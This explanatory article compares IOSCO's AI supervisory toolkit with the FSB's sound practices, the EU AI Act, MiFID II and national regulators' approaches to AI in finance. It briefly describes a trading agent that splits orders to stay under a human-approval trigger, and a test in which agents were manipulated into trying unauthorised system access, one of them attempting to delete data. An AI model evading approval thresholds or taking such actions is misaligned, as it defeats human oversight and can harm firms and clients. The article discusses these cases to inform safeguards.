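In its release, IOSCO also warned that recent advances in AI may make existing methods of cyberattack faster and let attackers use them more widely. IOSCO did not name a model. On the podcast, Nathanail's host mentioned Mythos, a model whose power had caused widespread alarm about what a malicious user could do with it. He expected firms to need AI models to defend themselves because people could not write code fast enough.

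IOSCO is examining how its AI work should reflect these risks and the need for "more continuous assessment and remediation". A yearly security test may have made sense when attackers needed months to find and exploit a flaw. If AI lets them do it in days, a firm can pass the test in January and be exposed by February. A supervisor could respond without a new rule by deciding that an existing duty to maintain secure systems now calls for much more frequent testing and faster repairs.

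IOSCO urged firms to find and fix weaknesses promptly but has not yet said what it will add to its guidance. At least one of its members, France's markets regulator (AMF), has separately called on firms to strengthen their defences against AI-related threats (*Cyber resilience*).

### Powers, staff and willingness

The inspection of the trading agent went well partly because the supervisor knew what to look for. She noticed that 2,400 approvals a day were too many, and she did not accept the agent's explanation of its own trade. A regulator without staff like her could ask the same questions and accept poor answers. Nathanail said the toolkit should work for emerging markets as well as developed ones, which seems realistic for asking the questions but less so for judging the answers.

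To help with this, IOSCO set up a forum on supervisory technology in 2026. Members share their experience there of the tools they use to oversee markets, and Nathanail hopes they will eventually develop some of the technology together. She said members were very excited about the forum, but that doesn't show that they have the money or data to act on it.

IOSCO's June 2026 survey on supervisory technology found that regulators mainly hope the technology will help them work more efficiently and get information sooner, according to XBRL International's *IOSCO maps the rise of SupTech, and AI’s appetite for good data* (2026). They cited AI most often as an enabler, but when asked what makes such technology possible in practice, they pointed to access to data.

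When IOSCO prepared the toolkit, most members that answered its survey were not using AI in their monitoring, although a few used it to spot anomalies or scan public filings. Only a few could monitor trading in real time. Some agencies have since gone further. Davis (2026), in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, reported on 4 December that they were using AI to monitor exposures and communications.

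The toolkit does not give the supervisor in the example a right to question the software company, and better staff and technology would not either. Regulators are also free to ignore the toolkit, though many probably intend to use it, since Nathanail said that members had asked for it. She argued that if supervisors in different countries ask broadly similar questions, firms will know what to expect and spend less on compliance. That benefit will be small if only some regulators use the toolkit.

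If many do, the toolkit could have more force than its non-binding status suggests. ipushpull claims that IOSCO's terms tend to appear in national rulebooks and supervisors' questions within a year or two. The company sells compliance tools, so it has a commercial interest in saying this, but Servais has made a similar point about IOSCO's influence on EU law. If five supervisors ask an asset manager about kill switches, it will probably install one, even if none of their rulebooks mentions it.

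## How does IOSCO's approach differ from those of the FSB, the EU and national regulators?

An asset manager preparing for IOSCO's questions will also have to read the FSB's twelve practices for financial firms, the EU's law on AI and any guidance from its own regulator. Much of the content overlaps. The texts differ more in whom they address and in what happens to a firm that ignores them.

| | Addressed to | Legal force | Specific to AI? | Main concern |
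|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOSCO's toolkit | Securities regulators | None | Yes | Investors, fair markets, financial stability |
| FSB's sound practices | Boards and senior managers of financial firms | None | Yes | Stability of the whole financial system |
| EU AI Act | Companies that build or use AI, in any sector | Binding, with fines | Yes | Health, safety, fundamental rights |
| EU investment-services rules (MiFID II) | Investment firms | Binding | No | Investors, orderly markets |
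| National securities regulators | Firms they license | Binding rules, often with guidance | Rules mostly no, guidance often yes | Investors, fair markets |

### The FSB's twelve practices

The FSB coordinates national financial authorities and international standard-setters such as IOSCO. Like IOSCO, it cannot bind anyone. Because it is concerned with the whole financial system, it considers AI alongside very different risks. In October 2026 it highlighted AI, volatile government bonds and private credit, according to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026).

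Since 2024 the FSB has singled out four weaknesses through which AI could threaten financial stability: dependence on a few suppliers, correlated markets, cyberattacks, and poor models, data or governance. The first three can hurt a firm even if it has done everything right.

In June 2026 it published a consultation draft of advice to firms, FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), and it issued the final version on 15 October. Four of the twelve practices concern the firm as a whole. The board aligns AI with the firm's strategy and appetite for risk, and the firm assigns clear responsibilities, adds AI to its risk management with proper documentation, and keeps its skills and controls up to date. The other eight concern individual AI systems. For each one, the firm should:

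- assess how important and how risky the use is;
- choose a model that suits the purpose;
- keep the data accurate, complete and secure;
- understand how the model reaches its results, or add controls where it cannot;
- test and monitor performance;
- match human oversight to the risk;
- manage AI-related cyber risks;
- manage its dependence on outside suppliers.

The draft also mentions unsuitable recommendations and poor disclosure among the risks to consumers, and a footnote adds that the passage may apply to investors too. But none of the twelve practices is specifically about suitable advice. IOSCO, by contrast, makes disclosure one of the four areas in its questions for supervisors. IOSCO would therefore be more helpful to a securities regulator worried about the retired client and her volatile fund, while the FSB would be more useful to a central bank preparing for a failure at a cloud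 provider.

The FSB calls its practices a menu from which a small firm can take only what it needs. It says it does not intend to create an international standard, but it "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to the practices. *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, from the law firm Linklaters, predicts that supervisors may use them to judge whether firms meet their existing obligations. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, also says they are likely to influence supervision, especially of firms that work in several countries. GFMA, the industry body that had urged IOSCO not to write AI-specific standards, asked the FSB to ensure that the practices and case studies do not become prescriptive rules.

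### When an agent must ask a human

The FSB goes further than IOSCO in telling firms what to do about AI agents. In its June draft, it suggested that firms list the actions an agent may never take and those that need human approval. For agents that handle clients' money, it suggested approval by one or two people for payments above a certain value, no direct access to payment systems, and an audit trail. It also suggested that firms study how people oversee the agents. A person who approves everything an agent proposes may be rubber-stamping, as the trader with 2,400 orders a day almost certainly was.

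The final version is stricter. Firms should oversee high-risk uses more intensively and set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The FSB also dropped the draft's line about treating agents as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change is sensible because a manager who thinks of an agent as a junior colleague will tend to assume it has a junior colleague's common sense.

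Suppose the asset manager in the earlier inspection replaces blanket approval with triggers. The agent may trade freely within a list of approved shares, but must ask before placing any order above €2 million or using a new source of data. If 1% of its 2,400 daily orders meet the first condition, the trader has 24 to examine in eight hours, or one every 20 minutes, which gives her time to think about each one.

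The weak point is the choice of trigger. An agent that breaks a €2.5 million sale into ten orders of €250,000 never has to ask, and it might do this for an innocent reason, such as getting a better price. A trigger based on the day's total sales of a share would catch this. Firms will probably discover some of these gaps only by testing. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes an FSB case study in which a large life insurer found in tests that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files.

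### Suppliers and cyberattacks

In its draft, the FSB also recommends that a firm whose supplier will not explain its model start with contracts that give the firm rights to information and audits, and with whatever the supplier already publishes, such as "model cards" that describe a model's data, uses and limitations. The FSB admits that these documents are rarely written with finance in mind. If the firm still knows too little, it can test more before launch, restrict the model to low-risk tasks, monitor it more closely, or negotiate warranties and indemnities. If these measures don't reduce the risk enough, the firm may decide not to use the model.

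An indemnity is compatible with the view of Nathanail, of IOSCO's staff, that sharing responsibility is a mistake, because a firm that recovers its loss from the supplier still answers to its client and its regulator.

The practices leave it to the authorities to map shared suppliers. Many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI-related vulnerabilities in October 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025).

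On cyberattacks, the FSB's draft is more practical than anything IOSCO has published so far. It recommends giving each agent only the permissions its task requires, separating the most valuable systems from the rest of the network, and using temporary protections when a fix is not ready. Orrick (2026) noted that the FSB did not write the practices to address the risks of frontier models, the most capable ones, although the FSB thought some would help. Two months later its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned about those models in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). Adopting all twelve practices may therefore not protect a firm from the risks that Bailey warned about.

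### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a binding law that covers every sector. It bans a few uses of AI and, in certain situations, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. "High-risk" systems must have risk management, good data, logs, technical documentation and human oversight. A company that breaches these requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

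Only two of the high-risk uses are specific to finance: assessing individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A bank that uses AI to screen job applicants also has a high-risk system, as does any other employer that does this. Investment advice, portfolio management and algorithmic trading are not on the list.

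If a bank uses one model to decide whether a customer can borrow €3,000 and another to recommend where she should invest €300,000, only the first is, oddly, high-risk under the Act. The distinction makes more sense given the Act's purpose, which is to protect people's fundamental rights, including access to essential services, rather than to rank financial losses by size. A person who cannot get credit or health insurance may lose that access.

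The Act does reach some companies that securities regulators generally cannot. Since August 2025 it has required the makers of general-purpose models to document their models and give information to companies that build them into their own products. In the earlier inspection, the software company that built the trading agent would be entitled to this information from the firm whose language model it rents. The asset manager, which bought the finished agent, would still have to get that information through its contract with the software company.

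The bans took effect in February 2025, and the high-risk duties for credit and insurance were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those duties until technical standards and other support were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027. Unless lawmakers adopted a postponement in time, lenders and insurers have had to comply since August 2026. A postponement would matter little to a broker that only gives investment advice, because its main obligations come from a different law.

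### MiFID II and ESMA's statement

MiFID II, the EU law that has governed investment firms since 2018, requires them to act in their clients' best interests, check that advice is suitable, manage conflicts of interest and keep records, whatever technology they use. For algorithmic trading, MiFID II and its detailed rules also require testing, limits on orders and a "kill switch" that cancels all outstanding orders at once. An EU broker that trades by algorithm must therefore have a kill switch whether or not its supervisor uses IOSCO's toolkit.

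In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national securities regulators, explained how MiFID II applies to firms that use AI to serve retail investors. It held the firm's management responsible for understanding and overseeing that use. It also covered employees' use of public chatbots, with or without their managers' approval. ESMA's statement resembles IOSCO's work in that it created no new duties, but national regulators can enforce the rules it explains. Although Servais sits on ESMA's board, the statement is a collective text and therefore poor evidence of his own views.

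The EU has the best-known AI-specific law in the world, but it regulates most uses of AI in securities markets through technology-neutral rules and guidance.

### National regulators

A regulator can rely on its existing rules alone, keep those rules and publish guidance on how they apply to AI, or write new rules for AI. Most of the regulators below use some version of the second approach.

The SEC in the US came closest to writing a new rule. In July 2023 it proposed requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest when their use of predictive technology put their own interests ahead of investors'. The proposal addressed much the same problem as the example of the model that recommends high-commission funds. The industry objected to the proposal's breadth, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025. That left the SEC without a rule designed for such technology,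 though brokers must still act in their retail clients' best interests when making recommendations, and the laws against fraud still apply.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies on its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and on rules that make named senior managers accountable. The FCA also runs an AI Lab, which the FSB cites as an example of a controlled setting where firms can test new forms of AI.

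Canada's provincial and territorial securities regulators, which work together as the Canadian Securities Administrators, published a notice in December 2024 on how existing law applies to AI. They created no new requirements, but asked the public whether the rules should change because of AI.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) took a more detailed approach. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, covering the board's role, inventories of AI systems, assessments of each system's importance, and controls throughout its life. The list resembles the one the FSB published seven months later. The main difference is that MAS supervises the firms, so it can ask them directly why they have not followed its guidelines.

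Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) is the most specific about investment advice. In a November 2024 circular to licensed firms, it classed the use of generative AI language models for investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk. Firms that use a model in this way should, among other things, have a person check its output for accuracy before the client receives it. The same app could therefore be high-risk in Hong Kong but not in the EU. The classifications differ because the SFC was concerned about investors receiving false information, while the EU's lawmakers were concerned about people losing access to credit or insurance.

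Some of these texts are about two years old, and regulators can revise guidance much faster than legislatures can amend a law. Even so, the texts show how little agreement IOSCO could have expected. Staff from the SEC, the FCA, MAS, the SFC, ESMA and the regulators of Ontario and Québec all sat on the working group behind IOSCO's March 2025 report, which SEC staff led. Servais's authority, Belgium's FSMA, was not listed as a member.

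### One firm under three sets of rules

Nathanail, speaking for IOSCO's staff on IA talks AI, called full alignment of rules unrealistic and "probably" undesirable, because countries differ in their legal traditions, markets and appetite for risk. She thought regulators could instead agree on what counts as an AI system, which risks it brings, and what supervisors ask firms about it.

Agreement on the first is already fairly advanced. She said most jurisdictions appeared to be converging on the definition of an AI system from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. IOSCO had used that definition in its 2024 surveys, though it did not think its March 2025 report needed a common one. A common definition matters more for supervisors who share information about the same firm.

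IOSCO's and the FSB's terms for human oversight match less closely. Under IOSCO's toolkit, an agent that trades within preset limits while nobody reviews its orders in real time is "human-out-of-the-loop". The FSB's draft has no such category. The closest is "human-in-command", in which people decide how much autonomy the agent has and set its limits. The same agent may therefore seem much safer to a board under the FSB's label than under IOSCO's.

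Suppose a broker offers one AI advice app in the EU, the UK and the US, and three supervisors ask it about governance, suppliers, disclosure and records. If each has 40 questions and all three share 30 of them, the broker has to prepare 60 different answers instead of 120. It can also keep one inventory of its AI systems and run one set of tests for false statements and biased recommendations. Shared questions would help the supervisors too, since they could compare the answers.

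The tests then show that the app favours funds that pay the broker a commission. All three supervisors understand the problem in the same way, but their laws treat it differently. In the UK, the broker generally may not accept commission from a fund provider for advising a retail client, so the payment itself is likely to be a breach. In most of the EU, the broker may accept commission if it doesn't present its advice as independent and meets conditions on disclosure and the quality of its service. In the US, it may accept commission if it discloses the conflict, takes steps to mitigate it and acts in the client's best interest.

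The broker therefore needs three different remedies for the same fault. These differences predate generative AI and come from long disputes about how clients should pay for advice. International AI rules would not remove them unless the rules also settled those disputes, which IOSCO has no power to do.
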